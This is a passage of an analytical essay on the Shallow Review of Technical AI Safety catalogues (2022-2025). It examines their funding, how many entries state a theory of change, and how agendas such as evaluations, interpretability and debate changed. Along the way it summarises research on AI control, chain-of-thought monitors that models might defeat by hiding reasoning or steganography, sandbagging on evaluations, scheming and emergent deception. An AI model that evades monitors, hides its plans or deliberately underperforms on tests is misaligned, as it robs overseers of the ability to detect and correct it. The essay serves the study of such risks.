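Excluding policy especially affects the coverage of theories of change, because some of them depend on governments. In 2024 the compilers wrote of evaluations, "You can't regulate without them." The review does not cover the people who would write and enforce the regulations, so an entry can mention regulators without covering what they would do with the evaluation results. An organisation can also fall out of scope by changing its theory of change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did theoretical alignment research for many years but then turned to policy, and in 2024 the compilers no longer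 treated it as within scope.

### Funding and the next edition

The first edition was unfunded. For the second, the compilers raised money through Manifund, a platform for charitable donations, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, added a $5,000 grant, recorded in its *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. The same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 edition. It also supports much of the research in the catalogue, and is the first funder listed in the 2025 entry on removing dangerous knowledge from models. In a section on conflicts of interest in the 2023 edition, Leech disclosed that he often worked with two of the groups he covered and that one funder had given his organisation an open-ended grant.

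Leech ended his introduction to the first edition with "See you in 5 years", but the second came out after only one. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, which is unsurprising because all three earlier editions came out between late November and the end of December. The next one may take a different form. Shortly after publishing the 2025 edition, one of the compilers told a commenter that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". Arb Research expects the field to become too large for people to catalogue by hand at this level of detail, even with the help of language models.

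## How many entries state a theory of change, and how specific they are

Nearly every entry in the Shallow Review has a theory of change. Excluding company profiles, Arb Research's 2025 post has 74 entries, of which 67 (91 per cent) have their own statement. Another six share one general statement on iterative alignment. The remaining entry, on control, appears to have none.

For this count, an entry is a heading under which the compilers describe a line of research. An entry has a theory of change if they wrote anything under the label "theory of change". The 2024 entry on using causal models to understand AI agents therefore counts, although the

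 text under that label is only "as above".

For all three editions, the table leaves out the appendices, headings followed only by links or a general remark, and the sections on organisations that pursue several agendas at once.

| Edition | Entries | Own statement | Shared statement | No statement | Share with their own statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49 | 48 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 2024 | At least 43 | At least 39 | Not counted | Not counted | Not calculated |
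| 2025 | 74 | 67 | 6 | 1 | 91% |

The figures for 2024 are minimums, and a percentage based on them could be too high or too low.

The share of entries that state a theory of change was already close to 100 per cent in 2023. The only exception was red-teaming, for which Leech gave a summary and listed people and papers, but no theory of change. The share appears lower in 2025 because the compilers divided one area differently. The everyday tuning of models was one entry with its own statement in 2023, but in 2025 it was part of a family of six entries that shared a statement. If those six count as stating a theory of change, the share for 2025 is 73 out of 74, or 99 per cent.

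Including organisations makes more difference, but only for 2025. Every organisation in the 2023 section on laboratories had a theory of change, so adding them leaves that year's share at 98 per cent. In 2025 the compilers no longer used a theory-of-change heading for companies, so adding the five company profiles lowers the share of entries with their own statement to 67 out of 79, or 85 per cent.

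A count based on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website could also differ from one based on the post, because the website repeats the general statement under individual entries. Other details differ too. For inoculation prompting, the post lists seven researchers and the website lists two. The website may therefore have a statement for control even though the post does not.

The 2025 entry for control has no theory-of-change statement, although the compilers estimate that 5 to 50 people work on the agenda full time and list 22 papers and posts. Researchers in this area assume that early powerful AIs are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. The compilers' summary includes a product (protocols for running such AIs), a use (getting work out of them) and a harm (sabotage), so it contains more of a theory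 of change than many of the statements in other entries. Both earlier editions had a statement for Redwood's control evaluations, so the omission in 2025 is probably an oversight.

### Why the share is so high

The compilers fill in the theory-of-change heading themselves, so they can complete it whenever they understand an agenda well enough to guess its purpose. Most of the wording seems to be theirs. Only three of the 67 statements, those on debate, brain-like AGI and "aligning to context", quote more than a phrase from what appear to be the researchers' own words. "Aligning to context" is an agenda for making AI take part in existing human practices instead of following separately stated goals.

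The compilers can list a critique only if somebody has written one, and about a third of the entries outside iterative alignment have none. If the compilers had included a theory of change only where the researchers had published one, just as many entries might have lacked it.

One entry, on Steve Byrnes's work on Brainlike-AGI Safety, has an extra line, "Agenda statement", which links to his full argument in his review of 2025 and plans for 2026. Byrnes thinks that people's social and moral instincts depend partly on particular brain circuits, and he wants to find out how those circuits work. The compilers' theory of change is that developers could then train AI on something closer to the rewards that shape human values. They also quote Byrnes's more cautious version, which is to "maybe adapt some aspects of those for AGIs" along with ingredients that have nothing to do with biology.

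Other entries link to similar documents without labelling them. The entry on asymptotic guarantees includes among its outputs the research agenda of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The entry on human inductive biases, which concerns similarities between how people and AI systems learn, lists a project plan. The entry on reinforcement learning safety, an agenda on making systems that learn from rewards behave well even when the reward is wrong, lists a research agenda under related entries. Readers have to pick these out by title from dozens of ordinary papers. The one "Agenda statement" label therefore understates how many groups have explained their agendas in writing, though the 91 per cent figure probably overstates it.

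### Scoring a sample of the statements

A completed field can contain anything from a full argument to a few vague words. To see how much the statements contain, one reader scored every fifth entry in the 2025 post, in the order in which they appear. The scores use the five questions that a complete theory of change answers:

- **Product:** the statement includes something the research makes or finds out.
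- **User:** it identifies a person or organisation that would use the product. "We" does not count.
- **Use:** it includes something that people could do with the product.
- **Harm:** it includes a particular bad behaviour or outcome. A general benefit such as "more aligned models" does not count.
- **Condition:** it includes something that has to be true for the work to succeed. A reason why the work is needed does not count.

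The scores cover only the theory of change, not the summary above it. A question mark means a second reader could reasonably disagree with the judgment. The lower score excludes judgments with question marks, and the higher score includes them.

| Entry | Product | User | Use | Harm | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning (putting rules or examples in the prompt) | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
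| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning) | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4–5 |
| Model psychopathology (studying strange behaviour in models) | Yes | No | ? | No | No | 1–2 |
| Data quality for alignment (getting better human feedback) | Yes | No | ? | No | ? | 1–3 |
| "Neglected Approaches" (testing overlooked ideas) | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
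| Learning dynamics (tracking how a model changes in training) | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | 3–5 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI (checking outputs against formal rules) | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | 3–5 |
| AI explanations of AIs (using AI to study other AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | 3–4 |
| High-Actuation Spaces (inferring goals whatever a system runs on) | Yes | No | No | ? | No | 1–2 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how systems form concepts) | Yes | No | Yes | No | ? | 2–3 |
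| Tools for aligning multiple AIs (testing and auditing groups of AIs) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Autonomy evaluations (measuring how long a task a model can finish) | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | 2–3 |
| Scheming evaluations (testing for models that hide their goals) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |

The sample is small and nobody has checked the scores, so they are only a rough guide. If elements scored with a question mark are excluded, the statements contain 30 of a possible 70 elements, or just over two each. Including them raises the total to 42, or three each.

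Almost all the statements include a product, and most include a use. On the strict reading, only four include a harm, three a condition and two a user. On the generous reading, four include a user, which is still the rarest element.

The 12 question marks mostly come from information that the compilers imply but don't state. In the statement on data quality, for example, they write that better feedback will produce "more robustly aligned models". Developers would first have to train models on that feedback, but the compilers omit this step. The agenda also works only if alignment depends heavily on data quality, which they present as a fact rather than an assumption.

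The statement on learning dynamics raises a similar problem. The compilers write that structures forming in a network leave traces that people can interpret, and the approach fails if they leave no such traces. They also expect "researchers" to step in early in training and prevent deceptive tendencies. "Researchers" could mean the people who develop the method or the staff who train the largest models, but only the staff are in a position to step in.

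Guaranteed-Safe AI includes a proposal for a gatekeeper, a system that sits between people and a dangerous AI and lets through only actions it can prove are safe. The statement doesn't identify who would install the gatekeeper, since the "human users" it mentions are users of the AI, and it doesn't describe the danger in any detail.

With evaluations, it is hard to tell where a capability ends and a harm begins. In the autonomy statement, the compilers give replication and speeding up AI research as examples of dangerous capabilities, but neither is harmful until a model does it in circumstances that people can't manage. The statement also stops at detecting the capability. In the neighbouring entry on self-replication tests, the compilers add that the results would let people introduce controls before they lose containment.

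### The missing users

The sample takes every fifth entry, so it misses the one on capability evaluations, whose statement names laboratories and regulators as users. Starting the sample at a different entry would have made statements that name users look slightly more common. But only one other statement among all 67 names a company or public body as a user. It is on AI explanations of AIs, and the researchers hope to "get invited to improve lab processes". One of the statements on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) also mentions laboratories, but only as the likely builders of AGI.

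In about 30 of the 67 entries, the compilers write "we", "us" or "our". People in the field often know who this means, since only the companies that train the models can apply most of the results. But some agendas depend on whether particular companies want to use them.

One example is harm reduction for open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers therefore want to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. The compilers say this makes the safeguards much harder to remove, but it works only if the developers who publish weights filter their data. In the same post, Arb Research writes that Chinese companies, which mostly publish their weights, "often don't attempt to be safe". If the compilers had listed these developers as users of the method, readers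 would have seen that persuading them is a large part of the problem.

There is a related gap in the statement on data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular examples in its training data. The compilers write that researchers could use it to audit proprietary models. But researchers outside a company usually can't see the training data, so they would need the company's permission or a method that works without the data. One paper listed in the entry seems from its title to be about finding such a method.

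For "Neglected Approaches", readers can partly work out the missing steps from another heading. AE Studio, the company behind the agenda, looks for "negative alignment taxes". An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a negative tax means that making the system safer also improves its performance or saves money. The stated theory of change doesn't go further, but the compilers also link the agenda to the problem that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. The idea is presumably that even careless developers would adopt a safety method that improved their product.

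### Reasons and routes

Several statements explain why a problem matters instead of how the research would reduce it. In the entry on tools for aligning multiple AIs, the compilers write that interactions between AI systems could change the future radically and that people need different tools to audit and control them. In the entry on scheming evaluations, they write that a capable model could hide its goals and pass ordinary tests. They warn in another entry outside the sample, on supervising AIs that improve other AIs, that faults in early models will spread to later ones trained on their outputs, so "supervision mechanisms are needed".

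All of these are good reasons to do the research, but a reader could accept them all and still doubt that the proposed tools would help. The statement on High-Actuation Spaces is the clearest case. It argues that complex AI systems could change their goals in ways that today's interpretability methods cannot predict, then proposes a method based on a "telic DAG", a kind of diagram for representing goals. It does not explain what anyone would do with this method.

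Seven statements are closer to the chains of small steps that Carol Weiss recommended, with arrows between the stages. In the statement on behaviour alignment theory, researchers form hypotheses about powerful agents, try to prove when they hold, test them where they can, and then design training environments that produce better behaviour. For agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, the chain goes from understanding agents to finding out what is impossible, and then to designing safe systems. The arrows make the order of the work clear, but neither chain includes who would build the resulting environments or systems, or what would persuade them to replace the ones they already use.

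The scores also allow a rough comparison with Larsen and Lifland's 2022 overview, in which 15 of 35 entries (43 per cent) had a product and at least one later step towards safer AI. Nine of the 14 statements in the 2025 sample (64 per cent) pass this test. In-context learning, model psychopathology, "Neglected Approaches", AI explanations of AIs and High-Actuation Spaces fail it. With a sample this small, the true share for 2025 could be from about 40 to 85 per cent. This is weak evidence that the entries became more specific, and much weaker than it would seem from the two headline figures, which rise from 43 to 91 per cent.

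### A statement with its conditions

The statement on chain-of-thought monitoring has the highest strict score in the sample. The users are supervisors, either people or other AIs, who look for misalignment, scheming or reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The approach depends on the written reasoning being faithful and on training not disguising it.

Readers can use these conditions to see which evidence matters. From their titles, all four critiques in the entry seem to question whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaningful or legible. One of the listed posts argues instead that the reasoning can be very informative even when it is not faithful. The separate entry on steganography evaluations covers tests of whether models can hide messages in their reasoning, which would defeat the monitor.

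The statement is less clear about what happens after a supervisor detects a problem. The company could block the answer, or it could penalise the model in training for the reasoning that revealed the problem. Blocking the answer wouldn't affect the reasoning, but penalising the model might teach it to keep the same plan and stop writing it down, which would break one of the conditions. A paper in the same entry, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, mentions this risk in its title. The theory of change would have been much easier to assess if the statement had included a few more words about how companies should use the monitor.

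### A list of assumptions with no route

The general statement on iterative alignment is detailed, but almost all of the detail is about conditions. The compilers list 11 assumptions, including that language models do not seem very dangerous and might develop into AGI, that progress is generally smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. The list also includes the assumptions that no mesa-optimisers (trained systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own) appear, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, that they think in roughly human concepts, and that they don't contain simulated agents, such as characters with aims of their own.

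The remaining assumptions concern training. The first is that training on noisy data can still produce human preferences. The second is that alignment is a superficial feature, so adjusting a model on the surface is enough. The third is that tuning a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want. The last, qualified with "maybe", is that a model's thoughts are translucent.

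The statement does not describe what the tuning team produces, how the team would find a fault, or which harm would become less likely. The word "iterative" suggests that developers release a model, see what goes wrong and correct the next one. Leech had included a similar account in the 2023 edition as a "steelman", so the compilers already had most of a theory of change.

The statement also covers six kinds of work, and it fits post-training best. Even there, three of the 16 papers have titles about hidden objectives, lie detectors and confessions, and seem to reflect more concern about deception than the list does. Steering and in-context learning leave the model's weights unchanged, so the assumption about tuning applies to them only loosely. Two of the five papers on in-context learning seem to be about how a network learns from examples in its prompt, and their purpose is probably closer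 to interpretability.

The mismatch is greatest for an entry called "black-box make-AI-solve-it", on using existing models to align later ones. Four of its five papers on debate also appear under the separate entry on debate, which has a worst-case target and a different theory of change, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. On the website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety labels steering, one of the six entries in the iterative family, "average case". A reader could therefore find the same paper on debate under a list of hopeful assumptions or under an agenda for the worst case.

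### A single vague line

The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The compilers name Vanessa Kosoy among its researchers and estimate that three people work on it full-time. Their entire statement of its theory of change is "Fix formal epistemology to work out how to avoid deep training problems".

Formal epistemology is the mathematical study of how an agent should form and revise its beliefs, so the line includes a product, a better theory of belief. "Deep training problems" could mean almost anything that goes wrong inside a system during training, so readers can't tell which problems the theory would solve or how. Under the sample's scoring rules, the line scores 1 on a strict reading, which counts only the product, and 3 on a generous reading, which also counts working out how to avoid the problems as a use and the problems themselves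 as a harm.

The summary above it is much more informative. The researchers want a theory that covers both people and the AIs they would like to have. The theory would define what it means for two agents to be aligned, and translate between its representation of the world and people's. It would also supply formal requirements for a training setup. An AGI trained to meet them would be coherent and resemble the theory's model of an aligned agent.

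This theory of change includes most of the steps and a clear final product. It omits who would use the product, though somebody would have to redesign the training of advanced AI to meet the requirements, and companies already have methods that make money. It also omits the condition that neural networks can meet the requirements, which may be impossible. But the compilers clearly knew more about the agenda than they put in the theory of change.

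Outside review did not solve the problem. Arb Research thanks Kosoy for help with the 2025 edition but does not say what she commented on. She may not have read the line, or may have found it accurate enough for readers who know her work.

### Whether one line can be specific

The compilers could reasonably reply that a short summary cannot replace a full argument. They had about two hours for each entry and wanted readers to learn what research exists and whom to ask for more.

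Length explains only part of the difference between the statements. The general statement on iterative alignment has about 85 words and scores 1, while the one on chain-of-thought monitoring has about 75 and scores at least 4. The statements on model psychopathology and learning dynamics are both just under 50 words, but the first contains one or two elements and the second three to five. Much of the psychopathology statement compares strange behaviour in models with the study of brain disorders in people.

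Short statements can also be specific. The one on sparse coding has 16 words, only four more than the line on the learning-theoretic agenda, yet it includes a product, a use and a harm. In it, researchers break down a model's internal activity into basic components and then use them to identify deception and other misbehaviour. The statement on AI explanations of AIs has about 25 words and includes a product, two groups of users and something for them to do.

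Brevity is a better reason for omitting conditions than for omitting other details. The three statements that clearly include a condition are the three longest in the sample. A condition usually needs its own clause, and the compilers sometimes have to explain a technical idea before they can state it. Leaving conditions out of a brief entry is understandable, but it removes the part that is easiest to test. Longer statements tend to score somewhat higher if the general statement on iterative alignment is excluded.

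The compilers could identify a user in a few words, as they did with "supervisors (human or AI)" in one entry and "frontier labs and regulators" in another. The summaries supply some of the products, uses and harms missing from the theories of change, but they don't add a clear user to any of the 14 entries. The compilers may have thought the user was obvious, or the researchers may never have said who would use their work.

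## How the recorded statements changed from 2022 to 2025

The Shallow Review reuses a lot of text from year to year, so many theory-of-change statements are older than the edition they appear in. When a statement changes, the researchers may have changed their minds, or the compilers may have reworded it or redrawn the boundaries between agendas.

Readers can trace four agendas from the 2022 overview to the 2025 review: capability evaluations, mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's algorithms from its parts), debate and iterative alignment. The table shows some of the key phrases side by side.

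| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | "so we can know if it's safe for labs to scale it up" | "capabilities overhang"; "close eye" | "close eye"; "frontier labs and regulators" | Same as 2024 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | "hopefully find better abstractions" | "auditing for deception and planning" | "principled enough to root out e.g. deception" | "high-confidence alignment auditing" in one entry, "immediate, measurable impact" in another |
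| Debate | One of DeepMind's projects, with no reason given | "Give humans help in supervising strong agents" | Same as 2023 | Same as 2023, under a new heading |
| Iterative alignment | "see if we can 'align' a current day LLM" | A list of nine assumptions, and a "steelman" | Ten assumptions, no steelman | Eleven assumptions |

### Capability evaluations

In 2022 Beth Barnes, at the Alignment Research Center, was building a dataset to measure how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully. Thomas and Eli describe the goal as an automated test of how far a model was from being dangerous. The test would measure ability, not whether a model was aligned. Larsen thought it could help only if AI improved fairly slowly, and he put the chance that progress would be too fast for such tests at about 70 per cent. Even with slow progress, somebody would have to persuade laboratories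 to act on the results.

Leech's 2023 entry covered many groups, including Barnes's, and started from a different concern. He wrote that most new models have a "capabilities overhang", meaning they can do things nobody has yet got them to do. He therefore thought people should track when each capability appears, so that developers know which security measures they already need. He hoped developers would then "extrapolate and eventually panic".

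*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* dropped the references to an overhang and to panic, kept the phrase "close eye", and added regulators as a second user. The mention of regulators may have come from a short section of the 2023 edition on "other evals", which were meant to produce politically persuasive measurements and case studies in support of regulation. Leech had kept these separate from the technical tests because his subject was technical alignment. The 2024 edition removed that section and made its purpose part of the main statement. Governments had also become more involved in testing by then, and the UK's AI Security Institute first appears among the names in this entry in 2024. The new wording could reflect either change, or both.

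Without the overhang, the statement no longer explains why a model's abilities might surprise its own developer. The compilers did not explain why they cut the mention of the overhang, but they still seem to worry about it. In 2025, Arb Research listed "underelicitation", the failure to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, as a criticism of four of the five companies it profiled.

The 2025 statement is word for word the same as in 2024, but all four critiques below it are new. Judging by their titles, two are about models that know when they are being tested or that deliberately do badly. Laboratories and regulators could watch such a model's scores closely and still be wrong about what it can do. The compilers cover this problem in a separate new entry on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the aim is to find out whether models are deceiving the evaluators. The main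 statement depends on this research, but readers would have to read both entries to see that.

### Debate

The 2025 statement on debate was written with more than debate in mind. The 2023 edition had no separate entry for debate. Leech covered it in entries on two groups, DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and a collaboration between researchers at Anthropic and New York University.

He quoted three aims for the DeepMind team: helping people supervise strong agents, making an agent's explanations match its real reasoning, and attacking models to bring out failures that don't occur in normal use. He described these as necessary but probably not sufficient for safe AGI. He called the other group's work "debate 2.0" and wrote that training on human ratings would start to fail as AI systems took on harder questions, so researchers needed a theory of which oversight methods would keep working,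 and then had to build the tools.

Both statements still appeared in 2024. In 2025 only DeepMind's remained, under the heading "Debate", and the compilers had added the UK's AI Security Institute to the listed names. The three aims make sense for a team with several projects, but attacking models to expose their failures is a different method from having two models argue. The main argument for debate, that the truth is easier to defend, appears in the summary, not in the theory of change.

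The Anthropic and New York University entry probably disappeared because its leaders had moved on to other work. According to Arb Research, by 2025 Sam Bowman led Anthropic's alignment evaluations team and Ethan Perez led its control team. Of the two statements, only theirs explained why existing training methods would stop being enough.

Meanwhile, researchers at the AI Security Institute had sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The compilers list the paper describing it under both debate and asymptotic guarantees, but they mention safety cases only in the theory of change for asymptotic guarantees. The debate entry therefore doesn't explain this use of debate.

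### Iterative alignment

In 2022, Larsen guessed that Anthropic's aims with its helpful, honest and harmless model were to see whether it could align a present-day system and to make other machine-learning researchers more aware of safety. Thomas and Eli list no assumptions for this work.

The list of assumptions first appears in 2023, under the heading "Prosaic alignment / alignment by default", and Leech's version has nine. In 2024 the compilers added a tenth, that tuning also steers a model away from unwanted behaviour, and in 2025 an eleventh, that language models don't seem very dangerous. They changed a few words but never removed an assumption.

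*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replaced the name "prosaic alignment" on the grounds that a field's name should be one its members would endorse. It did not apply this standard to the assumptions it imputed. Next to its list of orthodox problems, however, it noted that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing", which suggests that people who tune models may not accept that these are the core problems. The 2025 post omits this remark.

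In 2023 Leech mainly listed companies and organisations, whereas in 2025 the compilers name individual researchers, including Rohin Shah of DeepMind. They also name Shah under debate, an agenda with a worst-case target. He could reasonably work on both agendas, but being listed doesn't establish that he believes alignment is a superficial feature or that deception is hard for models to learn.

New evidence has not changed the list either. One assumption is that models can't easily deceive people without practice. Emergent misalignment, which Arb Research describes elsewhere in the 2025 post, seems to count against this, because a model trained on one narrow antisocial task becomes deceptive in ways that nobody trained or rewarded. The same research could also support the tenth assumption, which requires that tuning for some good behaviour can prevent a wide range of bad behaviour. If bad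 behaviours are linked inside a model, good ones may be as well, and the compilers write that researchers hope to find and strengthen this link.

### The argument over interpretability

In March 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, collected and published about 20 theories of impact for interpretability, meaning arguments for how it might reduce existential risk. These included using it to check models for deception, intervene during training, and speed up other alignment research.

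Five months later, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's overview gave only one motivation for Anthropic's interpretability work, the hope of better abstractions. Larsen doubted that the work would scale to AGI because he thought larger models were harder to interpret. An example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew would change his view. He also wanted Anthropic to publish less, since its findings could help people build more capable systems. Someone who read only the overview might have thought that nobody had worked out how interpretability would make AI safer.

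Leech's 2023 statement is much closer to Nanda's list. The entry was called "Ambitious mech interp", and its goal was to automatically find the circuits for everything in a network. Researchers could then work out whether the model would do bad things, and delete or edit it if so. The next table compares the uses in that statement with those in later ones.

| Intended use | 2023, "ambitious" | 2024, "good-enough" | 2025, reverse engineering | 2025, pragmatic |
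|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking models for deception or hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding out which concepts a model uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Helping other alignment research | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Making training safer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring and controlling a model in use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Targeting other alignment methods | No | Yes | No | No |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | No | No | Yes | No |
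| Changing a model's goals or mechanisms | No | No | Yes | No |

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already criticised several of these uses in August 2023, in a post against almost every theory of impact on Nanda's list. He argued that using interpretability to check models for deception was out of reach, that interpretability was a poor way to predict future systems, and that too many new researchers were going into it. Leech linked to the critique in the first Shallow Review a few months later and wrote, with low confidence, that the area "probably has its share of people by now".

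The 2024 compilers called the entry "Good-enough mech interp" and explained that most researchers wanted formal models good enough to find problems such as deception, not complete reconstructions of a model's algorithms. This could be a reply to critics who thought complete reconstruction was hopeless, although the compilers don't present it as one. Every later version includes checking for deception, which Segerie had considered out of reach. His arguments may not have persuaded the compilers or the researchers, or the compilers may have just kept a phrase that still seemed accurate.

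### Sparse autoencoders

The 2024 edition also had a separate entry for sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that describes the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept that people can understand. The entry's theory of change had the same two steps as in 2025, finding the components and then using them to spot misbehaviour.

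In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results relevant to the second step. They compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity, detected harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes did better, particularly on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

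This is fairly strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a problem that researchers can already define. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover unknown problems, because researchers need labelled examples to train a probe. Arb Research also lists papers whose titles claim that sparse autoencoders help steer models or remove dangerous knowledge.

Other critiques in the 2025 entry concern the first step. According to one title, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If so, the features are hard to see as a model's basic components, because a second attempt should find the same ones. According to another, the method can interpret networks with random weights, so an interpretable feature may not show that the model has learned anything.

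None of this changed either step of the recorded theory of change. The compilers renamed the entry "Sparse Coding" and removed a reference to a more detailed version by the researcher Lee Sharkey. They also raised their estimate of the full-time staff from 10–50 to 50–100 and changed the target case from pessimistic to average. The statements alone don't show that a leading team had turned away from the method.

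### Reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability

Around the end of the period covered by the 2025 review, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They said their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards safety problems where it could measure progress. The compilers listed the post as a critique of reverse engineering and as the first output in a new entry on pragmatic interpretability.

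Supporters of the two approaches disagree about how much people need to understand a model to make it safer. Reverse engineers want something like a circuit diagram, which would let them predict what a model will do in untested situations. Pragmatists start with a problem such as a hidden goal, try a simple tool, and test it on a task that stands in for the real problem.

A reverse engineer could object that a probe may work on today's examples but miss a more capable model that hides its goals in a new way. A pragmatist could answer that an incomplete circuit diagram has a similar weakness, because the deception may be in the part nobody has explained. Pragmatists at least find out sooner when a tool doesn't work. Whether that matters more than deeper understanding depends partly on how similar future models will be to the ones researchers can test now.

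In another post from 2025, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be one useful layer of defence. In 2022 he was collecting arguments he had heard, not all of which he endorsed, so he may not have changed his mind. The DeepMind team's move is clearer evidence of a change because the researchers describe it themselves.

The pragmatic entry also reflects technical progress. In 2023 and 2024 the compilers wrote of acting on "hypothetical real-time monitoring". By 2025 at least some of that monitoring existed, and they could list papers on probes that detect high-stakes conversations and on safety classifiers that save compute by reusing a model's own internal representations.

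However, the entry is poor evidence of how many researchers had become pragmatists. It lists the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff as "Other interpretability", where the compilers end the theory of change with the words "Or be 'pragmatic'". They probably made one entry from the other and copied the details. The names include David Chalmers, a philosopher whose listed paper is about interpreting AI in terms of propositions, which is quite different from testing simple tools on safety problems.

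The split may also explain why the statement on reverse engineering became more ambitious. The 2024 version covered people who would settle for a good-enough model of a network. In the 2025 version, reverse engineering would allow prediction in new situations and safe changes to an AI's goals, and the target case changed from pessimistic to worst-case. Moving the pragmatists elsewhere would have left the more ambitious researchers behind, so the statement could have changed without any researcher becoming more ambitious. Anthropic, for example, was still publishing methods for tracing circuits in 2025.

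### Agendas that appeared or ended

The 2025 "Graveyard" has only two items. One is half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including its work on JEPA, a design for systems that learn to predict the world. The other is the "science of evals", an attempt to make model testing more rigorous. Three more names appear in a list of organisations and agendas that were active but had no public output the compilers knew of.

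Many other agendas disappeared. The 2024 edition had entries for Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought, and for question-answer counterfactual intervals, a plan for giving an AI a fully mathematical goal. The 2025 edition has no entry for either and doesn't list them in the Graveyard. Shard theory, which treats an agent's values as many separate influences on its behaviour, appears only as a cross-reference. Alex Turner, one of its leading researchers, is listed in 2025 under several newer agendas, including inoculation prompting. He seems to have changed direction, but the compilers don't record when or why.

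In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to align an AI roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher and have it help with the rest of the problem. The 2024 compilers recorded that the team's name was gone and that many of the company's best-known safety researchers had left. In 2025, Arb Research noted that the team had "no named successor", though the compilers describe a Google DeepMind team with a similar aim, automating alignment research.

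The recorded theory of change for Conjecture, a company founded to work on alignment, changed before the company dropped out of the main list. In 2023 Conjecture planned to build a limited AI that reasoned in a human-like way, which would help people deal with AGI and make it politically easier to ban unlimited systems. In 2024 the compilers wrote only that the limited AI would provide the benefits of AI without the need for unlimited systems, and did not mention a ban. The company may have given up on the ban, or the compilers may have left it out to save space. By 2025 Conjecture was on the list of those without public outputs.

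Not every new entry records new work. Emergent misalignment is clearly new, since the compilers call it a new agenda that quickly led to a lot of research. They describe "representation geometry" as a new section, but its researchers include Paul Riechers and Adam Shai of Simplex, which already had an entry in 2024. "Scientist AI", a proposal for powerful systems that make predictions but don't act as agents, also got its own entry for the first time in 2025, though its best-known advocate, Yoshua Bengio, was listed under guaranteed safe AI in 2024.

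### Which causes the catalogues reveal

Changes to the taxonomy are usually the easiest to identify, especially when a statement moves from one agenda to another. In 2023, the theory of change for causal abstractions was to find every possible abstraction of a computation, translate them into human language, pick out useful ones such as deception, and intervene when a model used them. In 2024, almost the same words appear under natural abstractions, a related agenda led by John Wentworth, and causal abstractions has a new statement. The compilers probably decided that the reasoning had been Wentworth's all along, since Leech had cited his work in the original entry and Wentworth is unlikely to have adopted another group's reasoning word for word.

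It is hard to tell whether a statement changed because the researchers changed their views or because the compilers reworded it. In 2023 the statement on concept-based interpretability, which looks for high-level concepts in a model without explaining all its parts, ended with "thereby solving inner alignment". In 2024 it ended with "thereby enabling model editing and monitoring", a far more modest claim. The researchers may have lowered their expectations, or the compilers may have decided that the first version was exaggerated. The names listed under the entry also changed completely, so the more modest claim may belong to different people.

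The wording of an entry almost never shows by itself that researchers have changed their minds. The compilers sometimes give a reason for a change in wording, as they did for the name "iterative alignment". Otherwise, readers have to read a dated statement from the researchers. The catalogues often link to one, such as the post on pragmatic interpretability.

It is not always clear whether an edit was a researcher's correction. Leech's 2023 line on the learning-theoretic agenda was "work out how to train an aligned AI by first fixing formal epistemology". In 2024 and 2025, the goal was to avoid "deep training problems". Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the agenda, is not among the people Leech thanked in 2023, but she is the first person the compilers thanked in 2024. She may have asked for a less ambitious goal, or the compilers may have shortened the line without consulting her.

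## Whether the recorded statements match what the groups say

For a few agendas, readers can compare the Shallow Review's short theory of change with a much longer document by the researchers. Good examples are Steven Byrnes's yearly plan for his work on brain-like AGI and the research agenda of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For both agendas, the review's compilers describe the research fairly accurately but leave out most of the steps by which it is meant to make AI safer.

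### Steven Byrnes's plan

The compilers describe Byrnes's theory of change mainly as understanding human social instincts and adapting some of them for AGI. They also mention collecting data on how rewards and experience produce human values.

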